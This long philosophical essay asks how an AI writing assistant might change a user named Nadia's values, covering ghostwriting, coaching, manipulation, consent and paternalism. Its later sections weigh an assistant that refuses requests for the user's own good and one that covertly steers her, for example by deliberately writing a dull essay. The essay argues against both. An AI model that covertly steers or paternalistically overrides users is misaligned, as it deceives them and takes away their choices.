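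Learning can also make people harder to please. Pettigrew imagines Cheragh, whose idea for a novel meets her present standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. A good coach might raise Nadia's standards too, and she could end the year writing much better but liking her work less. In the invented case she rates a year of coaching at 9, but a real student's ratings might fall as her judgement improved. A designer who treated every fall in satisfaction as a failure would discourage the assistant from teaching anyone to be critical.

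The main difficulty is telling an aspiration from a daydream. Many people would like to have written a novel but don't want to write one. Nadia's actions are better evidence than her words. If she returns to the exercises, looks for better writers to read and asks why a sentence doesn't work, she is probably working towards something. The assistant should ask at the outset what she hopes to learn to appreciate and whose work she admires, and record her answers. Otherwise the company could claim she had hoped for any change it caused. Even a recorded aspiration doesn't show that the change came about in an acceptable way.

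If Nadia complains in the second week, the assistant shouldn't dismiss the complaint or treat it as her final view of coaching. It could remind her of the goal she stated, offer an easier exercise and let her stop if she wants to.

### Fulfilling a person's values over time

An aspiration is only one of the things a person cares about. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius treats wellbeing as the fulfilment of a person's values over time. A designer can read "values" as what a person cares about steadily enough to plan by, such as her friendships or her work, rather than what she happens to want this evening. A person does well if she succeeds by those values, which requires the values to fit together.

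Under this standard, the designer asks how the assistant could help Nadia serve several values at once, rather than which of three fixed policies she would rate highest. If she cares about writing and also about her friends, exercises on five evenings a week would serve her writing at the expense of her friendships, while exercises on two evenings might serve both. Unlike the Aristotelian standard, this one is based on the person's own values, so a biologist who doesn't care about prose loses nothing directly when her prose gets worse.

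People sometimes do better by changing a value. A runner with ruined knees may come to care more about training younger runners, and we would hardly want an assistant to keep her fixed on her old race times. But if changing values can be part of living well, so can changing them to ones that are easier to fulfil. Nadia has done this after ghostwriting, since she now values a steady flow of finished pieces and gets it.

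Whether Nadia is worse off depends on how the theory treats values that a person has given up. Parfit shows the difficulty with a second version of the Venice case, in which a man supports the city for fifty years, then loses all interest in it because of a new passion when he has only a few years left to live. If stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, and past desires count equally with present ones, it may be worse for him to stop paying for a city he no longer cares about, which few people would accept. But if abandoned values count for nothing, Nadia's ambition to write stops counting as soon as the assistant has worn it away.

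A more plausible rule would depend on what replaced the value and why. The biologist gave up on prose because research mattered more to her, so another of her values explains the change. Nadia the writer had no such reason and lost interest because the assistant was doing the writing. The man in Parfit's example falls in between, since his new passion explains why he stopped caring about Venice but doesn't show that he was right to stop.

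An assistant could apply this rule by keeping a short list of what Nadia says matters to her and going over it with her a few times a year. If something on the list no longer matters to her, the assistant should ask what took its place. It should also ask whether any of her values have started to conflict, because her ratings of single pieces or evenings wouldn't show this.

### When a person can't judge before trying

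All four approaches assume that a person can say something useful in advance about the lives she is comparing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot evaluate some experiences before they have them. Her work influenced Pettigrew, who struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends come to value time with a new child above time with their friends, and he knew the same might happen to him.

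According to Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, a person choosing rationally has to know her options, what each could lead to, how likely each outcome is and how much she would value it. In the choices Paul has in mind, she doesn't know the last of these. Someone who has never been a parent, for example, can't tell what it would be like for her. The experience may also be what Paul calls personally transformative. Pettigrew, in later work on nudges, explains this as an experience that changes a person's values. She then also doesn't know what standards she would judge her new life by.

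Villiger concludes that AI can't fill this gap, because the data needed to predict someone's values often don't exist. He generously assumes that the system draws correct conclusions from whatever data do exist.

One reply to Paul is that if most writers like Nadia came to love coaching, that is evidence that she would too. A defender of Paul can answer that Nadia can't learn from an average over other people what the year would be like for her, and that she may not want to decide what kind of person to become on the basis of a statistic. Both points show that the evidence is limited, but it still has some value. People accept similar evidence about medical treatments they have never had.

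Another reply, suggested by Pettigrew's framework, is to treat a person's future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would come to rate coaching at 9 and a 30 per cent chance that she would rate it at 2. Her expected later rating is 6.9. If her initial and later outlooks have equal weight, coaching scores about 5.5 instead of 6.5 and falls below plain help. The method needs only probabilities and ratings, but someone who has never experienced anything like the outcome may be guessing at both. Pettigrew also admits that his rule can rank the same options differently when she divides them into more detailed possibilities. His remedy is to include every detail that any of her selves would care about, so "a year of coaching" would have to include the evenings, the criticism and who wrote the final sentences.

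For much of what an assistant does, the most practical answer is to let people try the options. Nadia could write one piece with coaching, one with plain help and one from a ghostwritten draft. She would learn more from this than from any description, and she could stop at any time. Paul's argument is much stronger for parenthood, because people can't try having a child temporarily.

A trial makes sense when the user lacks experience, has little to lose and can easily go back. It should also be too short to change what she wants, because otherwise she would judge it by wants she didn't have when she agreed to it. One ghostwritten piece probably meets this condition, but six months of ghostwriting wouldn't, and a first dose of an addictive drug might not. Before the trial, the assistant should ask Nadia what would make her continue and what would make her stop. It should show her those answers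 afterwards and wait a few days before asking for a decision, so that the novelty can wear off.

The assistant should be careful with its own forecasts. Villiger takes up the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's point that a system can make its predictions of people's preferences more accurate by changing those preferences. An assistant that told Nadia she would love coaching and then prompted her every day might turn out to be right only because the prompts changed what she liked. Its developers shouldn't reward it for making an accurate forecast unless they can rule this out.

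When nobody can try the options first, the assistant can collect reports from people who chose differently, including those who regretted it. It can also ask questions, which Villiger compares to talking a decision over with a friend or a coach, where the insight is the person's own. Even then, two options may be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Villiger thinks a person can create new reasons for one of them by committing to it, and that AI can help her do this. Nadia may find that coaching and plain help are on a par. If so, more questions won't uncover a hidden preference, and the assistant should let her choose.

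## Telling growth from manipulation

To judge whether Nadia's new preference is her own, a reviewer has to find out how she came by it. If she has come to love writing after a year of coaching from an AI assistant, that doesn't prove the assistant did her good. People who join cults often love them too, and someone can sincerely hold a preference that a company gave her for its own ends.

### Why the history of a preference matters

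Philosophers discuss this distinction under the heading of autonomy, which means governing oneself by motives that are one's own. On one influential account, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes a serious problem with this account: manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflection as easily as her desires.

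Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If people govern themselves whenever they act on desires they endorse, she would be governing herself when she stifled her reluctance. Friedman thinks the reluctance may be more truly her own than the wish to obey. A reviewer could ask whether the woman also endorses her wish to be obedient, but the same doubt would apply to that endorsement and to any further one used to support it.

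John Christman's solution, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), was to look at how the desire developed. Mele quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). The person must either have attended to the desire's development without resisting it, or be someone who wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman says he hopes the model can cover values and character traits as well as desires.

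The clause about what she would have done matters most for ghostwriting, because people rarely notice themselves losing interest in something. If someone had told Nadia in the second month that her wish to write was fading, she would probably have resisted the change, because she had set out to become a good writer. In the coaching case, she notices her taste changing and continues. A reviewer can't observe what Nadia would have done, but can look for evidence on several narrower questions.

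### Disclosure

The first question is whether Nadia knew about the influence. Colburn holds that people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly, and that covert influence prevents this. He calls an influence covert if it could explain a person's preference only by staying hidden from her. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. If the manager then tells them what he did, they may still want ice cream, but either they now have their own reasons for wanting it or they regard the desire as an intrusive craving.

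Colburn deliberately doesn't condemn every influence that people fail to notice. Most preferences, such as wanting sleep, form without much conscious thought. A reviewer can test for covert influence by telling a random half of users how a feed has been influencing them, for example that it showed them jazz because jazz fans stay online longer. If the informed users lose their new enthusiasm and the others keep it, the influence probably depended on users not knowing about it. Some informed users may have lost interest only because they were annoyed with the company, so the reviewer should ask them why.

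Nadia knows who writes her pieces, so ghostwriting meets a narrow standard of disclosure. She also needs to know how a year of ghostwriting tends to affect a writer's interest in writing, and the company can tell her only if it has measured the effect. Even full disclosure isn't enough, just as a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't make a smoker's addiction an expression of her values.

### Reasons and experience

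Franklin and colleagues use "preference-change preferences" for people's wishes about how their preferences form. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also discuss "sludge", design that serves the designer by making it harder for people to do what is good for them, often by adding delay or complication. They suggest that auditors look for and remove mechanisms that change people's behaviour and preferences in ways those people would object to.

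Some acceptable changes don't come from argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against picturing the autonomous person as a cold calculator, since much of what people value rests on emotion and on their ties to others. Nadia's taste in prose will change mainly through practice. A more useful test is whether she could give what changed her as a reason for her new preference. After coaching, she might say that she cut the first sentence of a paragraph and found the rest livelier. After ghostwriting, she could say that she lost interest because she stopped writing, which explains the loss but doesn't suggest that writing is any less worthwhile. The reviewer should check her explanation, like any account of a past year, against the record.

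### Resistance and reversal

*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts by Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In Ammann's view, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new value is good. Ammann illustrates this with three imagined people who come to love jazz by different routes. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing videos about it, and within weeks is obsessed.

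Ammann distinguishes these cases by how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point, but the cult had undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley is an intermediate case, because nobody used force, but Finley wasn't looking for a new interest and the feed may have encouraged compulsive viewing. Ammann offers this account as a starting point and expects it to be tested against examples from parenting and education.

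In addition to applying Christman's conditions, a reviewer should check whether a person can leave as well as whether she consents, because she might object to what is happening to her and be unable to act on the objection.

Users also need to be able to live differently after they quit a service. Nadia could cancel a ghostwriting service in a minute, but if her ability to write alone has fallen to 2, she might need months of practice to get back to 4. Coaching is hard to reverse in another way, since she can't easily unlearn her taste and would now rate ghostwriting at 1. But she could still hire a ghostwriter the day she changed her mind. If reversibility means keeping the practical ability to live differently, coaching is more reversible.

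### Adaptive preferences and open options

A person can also direct a change herself and be mistaken about why she is making it. An adaptive preference is one that someone forms by adjusting to a narrow or unjust set of options. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, which Colburn discusses, takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasts the fox's reaction with character planning, in which a person knows her options are limited and deliberately shapes her aims to fit them.

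After a year of AI ghostwriting, Nadia finds it difficult to write alone. If she says that writing alone was never worth doing, she sounds like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If she says that she has let the skill go and would rather spend her time on something else than relearn it, she is adapting deliberately. Elster notes that people who adapt unconsciously tend to overshoot and disparage what they can't have, while people who adapt deliberately tend to value what they can have more highly. A reviewer could listen for these signs, but Colburn explains the difference by covert influence, which stops working once the person recognizes it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

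This explanation leaves out people who adapt knowingly. A woman in a town where no employer hires women may deliberately lower her ambitions. Her planning may be fully autonomous, but her preference is poor evidence of what would be good for her. The reviewer has to ask which options were missing when she formed the preference and find out what she would choose if she had more of them. Martha Nussbaum's ten capabilities could serve as a checklist of what might be missing.

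An assistant can narrow someone's options by relying on an old picture of her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models this with two quantities, the user's current values $V$ and the assistant's estimate of them $M$. At each step, the assistant's influence moves the user's values by

$$\Delta V=\alpha\,(M-V)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull. The estimate in turn moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $V$. Suppose Nadia's interest in writing has risen from 4 to 7 because of a friend, but the assistant's estimate is still 4. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the assistant pulls her back by 0.6 points in one step. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, its estimate rises only to 4.3.

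In the simulations, a strong pull of fixed strength kept people from adapting when conditions around them changed. People in the model also use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a user and an assistant can keep agreeing happily while both lose touch with the world. The researchers assumed the pull and didn't measure it in real users, so this is a risk to test for. Such a failure would fit Ammann's warning against systems that prevent legitimate change.

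### Tests as limits on what a system may do

A reviewer can apply these tests afterwards, but Kanwal and Tran propose building similar ones into the system. Their system tries to improve a person's wellbeing, which they take to include both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences. Because the system can only estimate wellbeing, and can also change the person, they restrict it to policies that meet five constraints, called "meta-preferences", on how it may change that person.

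One of them, inner coherence, concerns conflict between the layers of a person's wants, from momentary urges to general values. The designer adds up the conflict at every step and sets a limit on the total:

$$d_0+\gamma d_1+\gamma^2 d_2+\dots+\gamma^T d_T\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

Here $d_t$ is the conflict at step $t$, which is high when the person's layers favour incompatible actions, given her situation and her beliefs about it. The factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can make later conflicts count for less, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the limit. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works long hours to support a family and so has less and less time for it. They suggest that this person may need to revise the goal of earning more so that it serves the deeper commitment again.

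But the formula doesn't favour that solution. The conflict would also disappear if the person stopped caring about the family, just as Sherlock's would if he stopped minding his drug use. In Nadia's case, coaching may set her ambition against her wish for free evenings for several months, while ghostwriting eases the conflict almost at once. A strict limit on conflict would therefore favour ghostwriting. Discounting makes this worse, because learning tends to cause conflict early, when it counts almost in full.

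Another constraint, reflective endorsement, concerns regret:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ is the person's dissatisfaction with the whole history of the interaction, $\tau$, judged by her preferences at the final step, $\theta_T$. The designer again sets the limit, $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$. Kanwal and Tran say that $D_{\text{refl}}$ should be high when she would prefer a readily available alternative. They leave the exact measure open, so for Nadia we can use the gap between the policy she would now rate highest and the one she lived through. She rates ghostwriting at 9 after a year of ghostwriting, coaching at 9 after coaching, and plain help still at 6 after plain help. In each case she rates nothing higher, so the gap is zero and the policy passes, however low the designer sets the limit.

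Retrospective endorsement is a person's approval, after a change, of both the change and how it came about. Requiring it can rule out changes that the user later regrets. Its main weakness is that an assistant can still meet the requirement if it also removes the outlook from which she would have regretted the change.

The remaining constraints can separate the policies, though two of them depend heavily on choices that Kanwal and Tran leave to the designer.

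| Constraint | What it limits | Result for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between layers of wants | Likely to favour ghostwriting over coaching |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction at the end | All three policies pass |
| Bounded influence | Size and speed of preference change, compared with a baseline | Depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Growth of factual errors that affect preferences | All three pass if the assistant is honest about her progress |
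| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when her aims are unclear | Favours coaching |

If plain help is the baseline for bounded influence, ghostwriting's distance from it is about 4.6 and coaching's is about 6.7, as calculated earlier, so a limit of 5 would allow ghostwriting and forbid coaching. But Kanwal and Tran say that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. If a tutor would have given Nadia the same outlook as the coaching assistant, coaching's distance is zero and ghostwriting's is about 10.7, so the same limit would allow coaching and forbid ghostwriting. A designer who picks the tutor as the baseline has already decided that learning to write is an appropriate change for her.

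Empowerment matches the earlier test of reversibility, since a writer who was coached can still delegate, while one who relied on a ghostwriter may no longer be able to write. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this constraint. They say that their five constraints are only one possible set, and that systems with more influence over people should meet stricter requirements. The framework is useful because designers who follow it must write such choices down, which lets others dispute them.

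### Prior consent and outside checks

The natural fix is to require approval beforehand as well. Applying the same measure of dissatisfaction to initial Nadia gives 0 for plain help, 1 for ghostwriting and 2 for coaching. A limit below 1 therefore allows only plain help, and a limit of 1 also allows ghostwriting. Coaching is allowed only if the limit is at least 2, so any limit that lets Nadia have coaching fails to protect her from ghostwriting.

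Those figures come from her ratings of a whole year, evenings included, and don't show whether she would consent to a change in her values. Before the year starts, the assistant could ask whether she would be content to lose most of her interest in writing, and whether she would be content to care more about her own sentences and less about quick results. She would probably refuse the first change and accept the second, even while rating coaching at 4, so asking for her consent would separate the two policies. The consent has to be specific, because agreeing to a company's terms of service isn't agreeing to become a different sort of person.

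Prior consent also has limits. The obedient wife might agree in advance to training that made her more obedient. Someone who has never cared about music can't fully understand what she is agreeing to when she sets out to love it. And if earlier consent were always necessary, Nadia could never acquire a value she hadn't thought to approve, which would lock her into her existing values much as judging by initial preferences does.

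A check by someone the system hasn't influenced deals more directly with the problem of grateful users. An editor who has never used the assistant could compare Nadia's unaided pages from January and December and read the record of what the assistant did. Ghostwriting hasn't shaped the editor's outlook, so she can notice a loss that Nadia no longer minds. She can also judge much of the process without deciding how much writing should matter to Nadia, because she can see whether the assistant warned Nadia and what happened when Nadia tried to work alone.

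But outside reviewers may be biased too. An editor may overvalue prose, and old friends may miss the person they knew. The obedient wife's neighbours might approve of her obedience. If almost everyone used similar assistants, it would also be hard to find reviewers the assistants hadn't influenced, and a second chatbot trained on the same kind of feedback would be a poor substitute. Using several reviewers with different interests would help, particularly if Nadia chose some of them before the year began.

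A further check, suggested by Christman's conditions, is to ask Nadia about the change while it is under way. After six weeks, the assistant could tell her that she has sent it notes for every piece and hasn't opened a blank page, and ask whether she wants to go on like this. She would then be answering while she still had much of her old outlook.

### Considered change and noise

All of these checks assume that a reviewer can tell when someone's preferences have changed, but people's answers also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this variation with choices about kidney transplants. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children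 and any past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when one fact favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, and more often when the facts were more evenly divided. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. A person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (rank correlation −0.12).

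To look for causes, the researchers divided participants at the median, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their models were. This put 147 people in the steadier half on both measures and 153 in the less steady half on both. Another 49 had steady answers but shifting models, and 55 had the reverse. (A median split always produces halves, so these numbers don't tell us what share of people are unreliable.)

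The 55 people with steady answers came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have made a considered change after working out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. The 153 kept changing the weight they gave to different facts and spent less time on each choice than the 55 did. This looks more like noise, though some may have been taking each case on its merits. The study can't show what fraction of the changes were considered, because choices alone don't show why a person changed her mind, but its design could narrow the range of estimates. Someone who gives two answers to the same pair in one sitting probably hasn't revised her principles, whereas someone who is consistent within each session but not between sessions may have. The 6 to 20 per cent figure combines both kinds of inconsistency.

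The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and most of those who started didn't complete three valid sessions. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on a single measurement. Initial Nadia prefers plain help to ghostwriting by only one point, which might only reflect her mood that day. The designer should ask her several times before the assistant starts work, and count a later shift as a change only if it is larger than her usual variation. He should also ask for her reasons, which are the best evidence that she has reconsidered. Guessing from choices would serve some users much worse than others. In the study, a model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest.

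### Where the tests conflict

Disclosure can interfere with therapy. A man who believes he is worthless may need questions that unsettle this belief, and some would work less well if the therapist announced the purpose of each one. He may also not endorse the change beforehand, because he thinks his low opinion of himself is accurate. But the therapist can explain at the outset that the sessions will challenge how he sees himself, and describe her methods. That satisfies Colburn's concern, since the man can know why his opinion changed and still hold the new one. The concern would remain for a therapy chatbot that had to conceal its method because clients who understood it would reject the result.

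Schools fail more of the tests, because a child can't give informed consent to learning to read, the law may not let her leave, and her later approval comes from a mind her teachers helped form. Few people would call this manipulation, but her approval isn't enough to justify it, since a cult that raised children could point to the same kind of approval. Better evidence is whether her education gave her more choices about how to live and taught her to question her teachers. An assistant for adults can't be excused in the way compulsory schooling is, because an adult like Nadia can consent and leave.

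During recovery from addiction, a person's earlier and later decisions can conflict. Suppose a woman enters a clinic and asks the staff to talk her out of leaving in the first week. On the third day she wants to go. The staff would say nothing if a right to resist always came first, but would try to persuade her to stay if prior endorsement did. In an example from Mele, a sprinter has learned from spectators' pranks to ignore shouts at the starting line unless she sees something in her way. A shout gives her a brief desire not to run, but she runs anyway. That desire doesn't make her running any less her own, though Mele adds that things might be different if she judged it best to stop and couldn't. The staff should likewise try to find out whether the woman now thinks treatment is a mistake or only craves the drug, although in withdrawal she may not be able to tell them.

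Kanwal and Tran's constraints work badly for a contented user whose urges and values all favour the drug. She has little inner conflict, and early recovery would bring a great deal. If the baseline for measuring influence is what would happen without intervention, recovery also counts as a very large influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that such a baseline isn't enough when addiction already shapes a person's preferences, and that intervention may then be needed to preserve the person's agency. To reach that conclusion, a designer needs a view of what the drug is doing to her life as well as the history of her preferences.

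A drug user who never wanted to quit, but is grateful years later for having quit, has endorsed the change only in retrospect. That endorsement still deserves more weight than Nadia's approval of ghostwriting. The recovered user has experienced both lives and could go back to the drug, while Nadia has lost much of the skill she would need to find out what she gave up.

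## When a system may act on its view of someone's good

Suppose the designer has concluded that a year of ghostwriting would be bad for Nadia, who set out to become a good writer. He still has to decide what the assistant may do about it. It could write whatever she asks for, mention its doubts or refuse. A friend, a writing teacher and a shop assistant could all share his opinion and still have different obligations to her.

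### Understanding a request and helping with it

Sparks and Wright distinguish interpreting, which is working out what a person wants, from assisting, which is acting on that interpretation. They think an assistant may take some liberties in interpreting, because people's deepest concerns are vague. Most of us want good relationships and success at work without being sure what would count as having them. If Nadia asks for help with her openings, the assistant has to guess whether she wants them shorter, more striking or more honest, and some idea of what makes writing worthwhile will help it guess well. A wrong guess does little harm, because she can correct it.

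How far a system should help someone pursue a goal is a separate question. Stuart Russell rejects "loyal" machines, which would help their owners with anything, because some owners want to hurt other people. Sparks and Wright add that a whole society can want something bad, so agreement doesn't make a goal acceptable either. They argue on these grounds for limiting what an assistant does for Ebenezer, the man who wants only money. The argument is convincing when his pursuit of money would injure others, but weaker when only he suffers, which is the kind of case a standard of the user's own good has to deal with.

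Keeping the tasks apart also makes the assistant more honest. It can record that Nadia wants to become a good writer and still write tonight's essay for her, or record that she wants a finished essay and openly refuse. It shouldn't decide that "write my essay" means "teach me to write it" and set her an exercise. That would present a refusal as an interpretation, and Nadia might not realize there was a decision she could object to.

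### Paternalism and disagreement about the good life

Sparks and Wright count even a machine's refusal to help as paternalistic if the justification is the person's own good. They present two objections to an Aristotelian assistant that would refuse for this reason.

One objection is that people have a right to decide what is good for them, even when they are wrong. Ebenezer may be mistaken about money and still be entitled to his mistake, as long as he harms nobody else. The same goes for Sherlock, who uses a drug against his own better judgement. If he uses it voluntarily, only his actual consent could justify coercing him, not the consent he would give if he were thinking clearly.

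Sparks and Wright link this objection to Mill's liberalism. A Millian assistant would defer to people's decisions about their own good except when those decisions would harm others. Harm here means damage to interests that rights protect and that concern what Mill called the "essentials of human wellbeing". So even this assistant needs some view of wellbeing to know which interests are essential, though that view can be much thinner than Aristotle's.

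The other objection comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people go on disagreeing about how to live because of the "burdens of judgment", the factors that make correct answers hard to reach. Those who recognise this are unwilling to impose their own full account of the good life on others. Ebenezer's defender therefore doesn't have to claim that greed is good, only that a software company shouldn't decide that for him. If one company's assistant held all its users to a single account of the good life, it would be more like an established church than an opinionated friend. The objection is stronger because these systems have so many users. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month.

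An Aristotelian could answer that people would be grateful afterwards if the assistant understood their good better than they do. Gratitude is poor support, because an assistant can produce it, as ghostwriting does in Nadia. Sparks and Wright consider this reply but prefer the earlier point that people have special access to the human good, so an assistant depends on them for evidence. This helps with the worry about losing control of machines. But an assistant could still consult Ebenezer carefully and then overrule him, and Sparks and Wright admit that their reply doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism.

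A stronger Aristotelian reply is that choosing is one of the abilities a person has to develop. If the assistant makes Nadia's decisions, she loses practice in making them, even when it decides well. An Aristotelian therefore has his own reason to leave people alone, though other reasons can outweigh it. If a drug is destroying someone's ability to choose, the same concern for choice is a reason to step in, whereas someone who believes in a right to choose would still ask for consent.

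Sparks and Wright also suggest that an assistant needs some conception of the good to avoid helping people harm themselves. They concede that a thin conception might be enough for that, and that a thin Aristotelian account may differ little from a liberal one. It therefore seems sensible for the assistant to draw on a rich view of Nadia's good when it interprets her requests and gives advice, because she can ignore advice. It should refuse only on the basis of the thin part of that view, which covers serious damage that almost anyone would recognise.

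### Prosperity without choice

Some philosophers would say that an assistant can't give people wellbeing by choosing for them, however well it chooses. In *Reconceiving ‘Wellbeing’ in AI Governance*, Scaltsas argues that wellbeing in the Aristotelian sense includes the person's own choice, or *proairesis*, of what is good for them. He expects AI to govern society by deciding what is good for each person. If its designers did well, everyone would have health care, education, work and somewhere to live, but Scaltsas calls this "social prosperity", not wellbeing. He asks whether we could justify exchanging wellbeing for social prosperity, and whether we will get to decide on it democratically.

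His prediction is the weakest part of this, since he doesn't explain why AI that helped to provide houses and hospitals would also have to make people's decisions. The exchange is easier to imagine on a small scale. Nadia might let the assistant choose her topics, then which commissions to accept, then whether to leave her job. If its choices went well, she would gain money and reputation each time, but nobody would have asked her whether she wanted to stop running her own life. A hedonist would see no loss in this unless she felt worse. Someone without a home might reasonably accept the exchange. Scaltsas's second question is more useful to a designer, because people can refuse an exchange only if they notice they are making it.

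### Who sets the goals

Laukkonen and colleagues would let users decide what their assistant is for. Some people may want one that simply follows instructions, and others may choose one that supports their long-term development. The paper distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her. On this view, an assistant that refuses to write an essay for Nadia because she set that rule in January is carrying out her plan. The same refusal would wrong her if the assistant made it because its maker thinks writers should write, since it would then be carrying out the company's plan.

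This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but it depends on when she sets the goals. If the assistant asked her after a year of ghostwriting, she would probably ask for more of it. Laukkonen and colleagues also want communities to set goals, and a community may choose goals that some of its members reject. The obedient wife's neighbours might choose an assistant that reminded her of her duties. And many users will never open the settings, so whoever writes the default chooses for them.

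Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system follow the norms of its role, which is one way to write the default. In their description, a good general assistant doesn't assume that it knows a person's preferences, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When she faces a hard choice between options that may not be comparable, it helps her decide in an informed way without claiming to know which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wants to do harm out of anger, and it might refuse a direct request to harm others.

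Writers, editors, teachers and readers could help negotiate these norms for a writing assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that the people a practice could harm most may deserve more weight. A ghostwriting service and a writing tutor would probably have different rules, so Nadia could expect them to answer the same request differently and would know beforehand which kind of help she was getting.

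A general assistant can be a user's ghostwriter one hour and her tutor the next. Each role narrows the range of proper responses, but the user still has to say which role she wants. The two proposals therefore work best together, with a negotiated standard as the default and the user's goals determining how it applies to her.

### From asking to covert steering

Even an assistant with a good default and a clear record of Nadia's goals will sometimes receive a request that seems bad for her. It can respond in six ways, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

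| Response | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Shall I finish your draft or write a new one?" | Real doubt about what she wants |
| Inform | Tell her how many recent pieces it wrote | A relevant fact that she may have missed |
| Offer an alternative | Suggest editing her rough draft instead | An option that serves a goal she has stated |
| Add friction | Ask for a paragraph of her own before it starts | Her earlier agreement, or serious harm that a short delay could prevent |
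| Decline | Refuse to write the essay | Her own standing instruction, serious damage to her, or harm to others |
| Steer covertly | Write a dull essay on purpose so that she goes back to writing her own | Almost nothing |

A simple sum shows why the stronger responses need more justification. Let $p$ be the probability that a response would be good for her, $B$ the benefit if it is, and $C$ the cost if it isn't. Let $A$ be the cost to her of having someone overrule her, which she bears in either case. The response is worth making only if

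$$pB-(1-p)C-A>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{A+C}{B+C}$$

When the assistant asks a question, $A$ and $C$ are close to zero, so a slight suspicion is enough to justify asking. Both can be large when it refuses. If $A$ is at least as large as $B$, no degree of confidence justifies acting. Someone who believes in a right to choose would go further and say that no one may weigh $A$ against a benefit.

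Even the weak responses can be intrusive, for example if an assistant asked Nadia about her personal growth every time she wanted a comma moved. Information can also become pressure if the assistant keeps repeating it or mentions only the facts on one side. It is usually enough for the assistant to state the information once, clearly and with the evidence behind it.

Friction has a poor reputation because companies use it to keep people from cancelling subscriptions. It is easier to defend when users can see it, know the reason for it and can get past it quickly. A delay suits choices that people make in a passing mood, since anyone who still wants the same thing an hour later can have it. A delay is of little use when someone's mind is already made up.

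Declining may not be paternalistic. A human ghostwriter can turn down a job without interfering in anyone's life, because the client can go elsewhere. But a ghostwriter usually turns down work for her own reasons, whereas the assistant would be refusing for Nadia's sake. Much also depends on whether Nadia has alternatives. If most people used one assistant, or if she could no longer write without it, its refusal would take away an option and come close to coercion. An assistant that has made her dependent on it therefore has less right to refuse her suddenly than one she hardly uses.

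Covert steering is the hardest to defend because it removes the checks that make the other responses tolerable. If the assistant deliberately writes Nadia a dull essay without telling her, she can't object as she could to a refusal. She also can't tell the assistant that it has misread her, so it loses evidence about her good that only she can give. Outsiders would have trouble distinguishing a company that secretly steers users for their benefit from one that does so for profit.

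A defender might point to teachers who pretend not to know an answer. Students generally expect this and would not feel betrayed to find out. If Nadia had agreed that the assistant could sometimes hold back help without telling her when, she would have authorised the method, even though she couldn't spot each use. Without such an agreement, the only defence left is the hope that she will be grateful later.

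### The night before the deadline

It is eleven at night and Nadia has an essay due at nine in the morning. She has notes but no draft, and she asks the assistant to write the whole thing.

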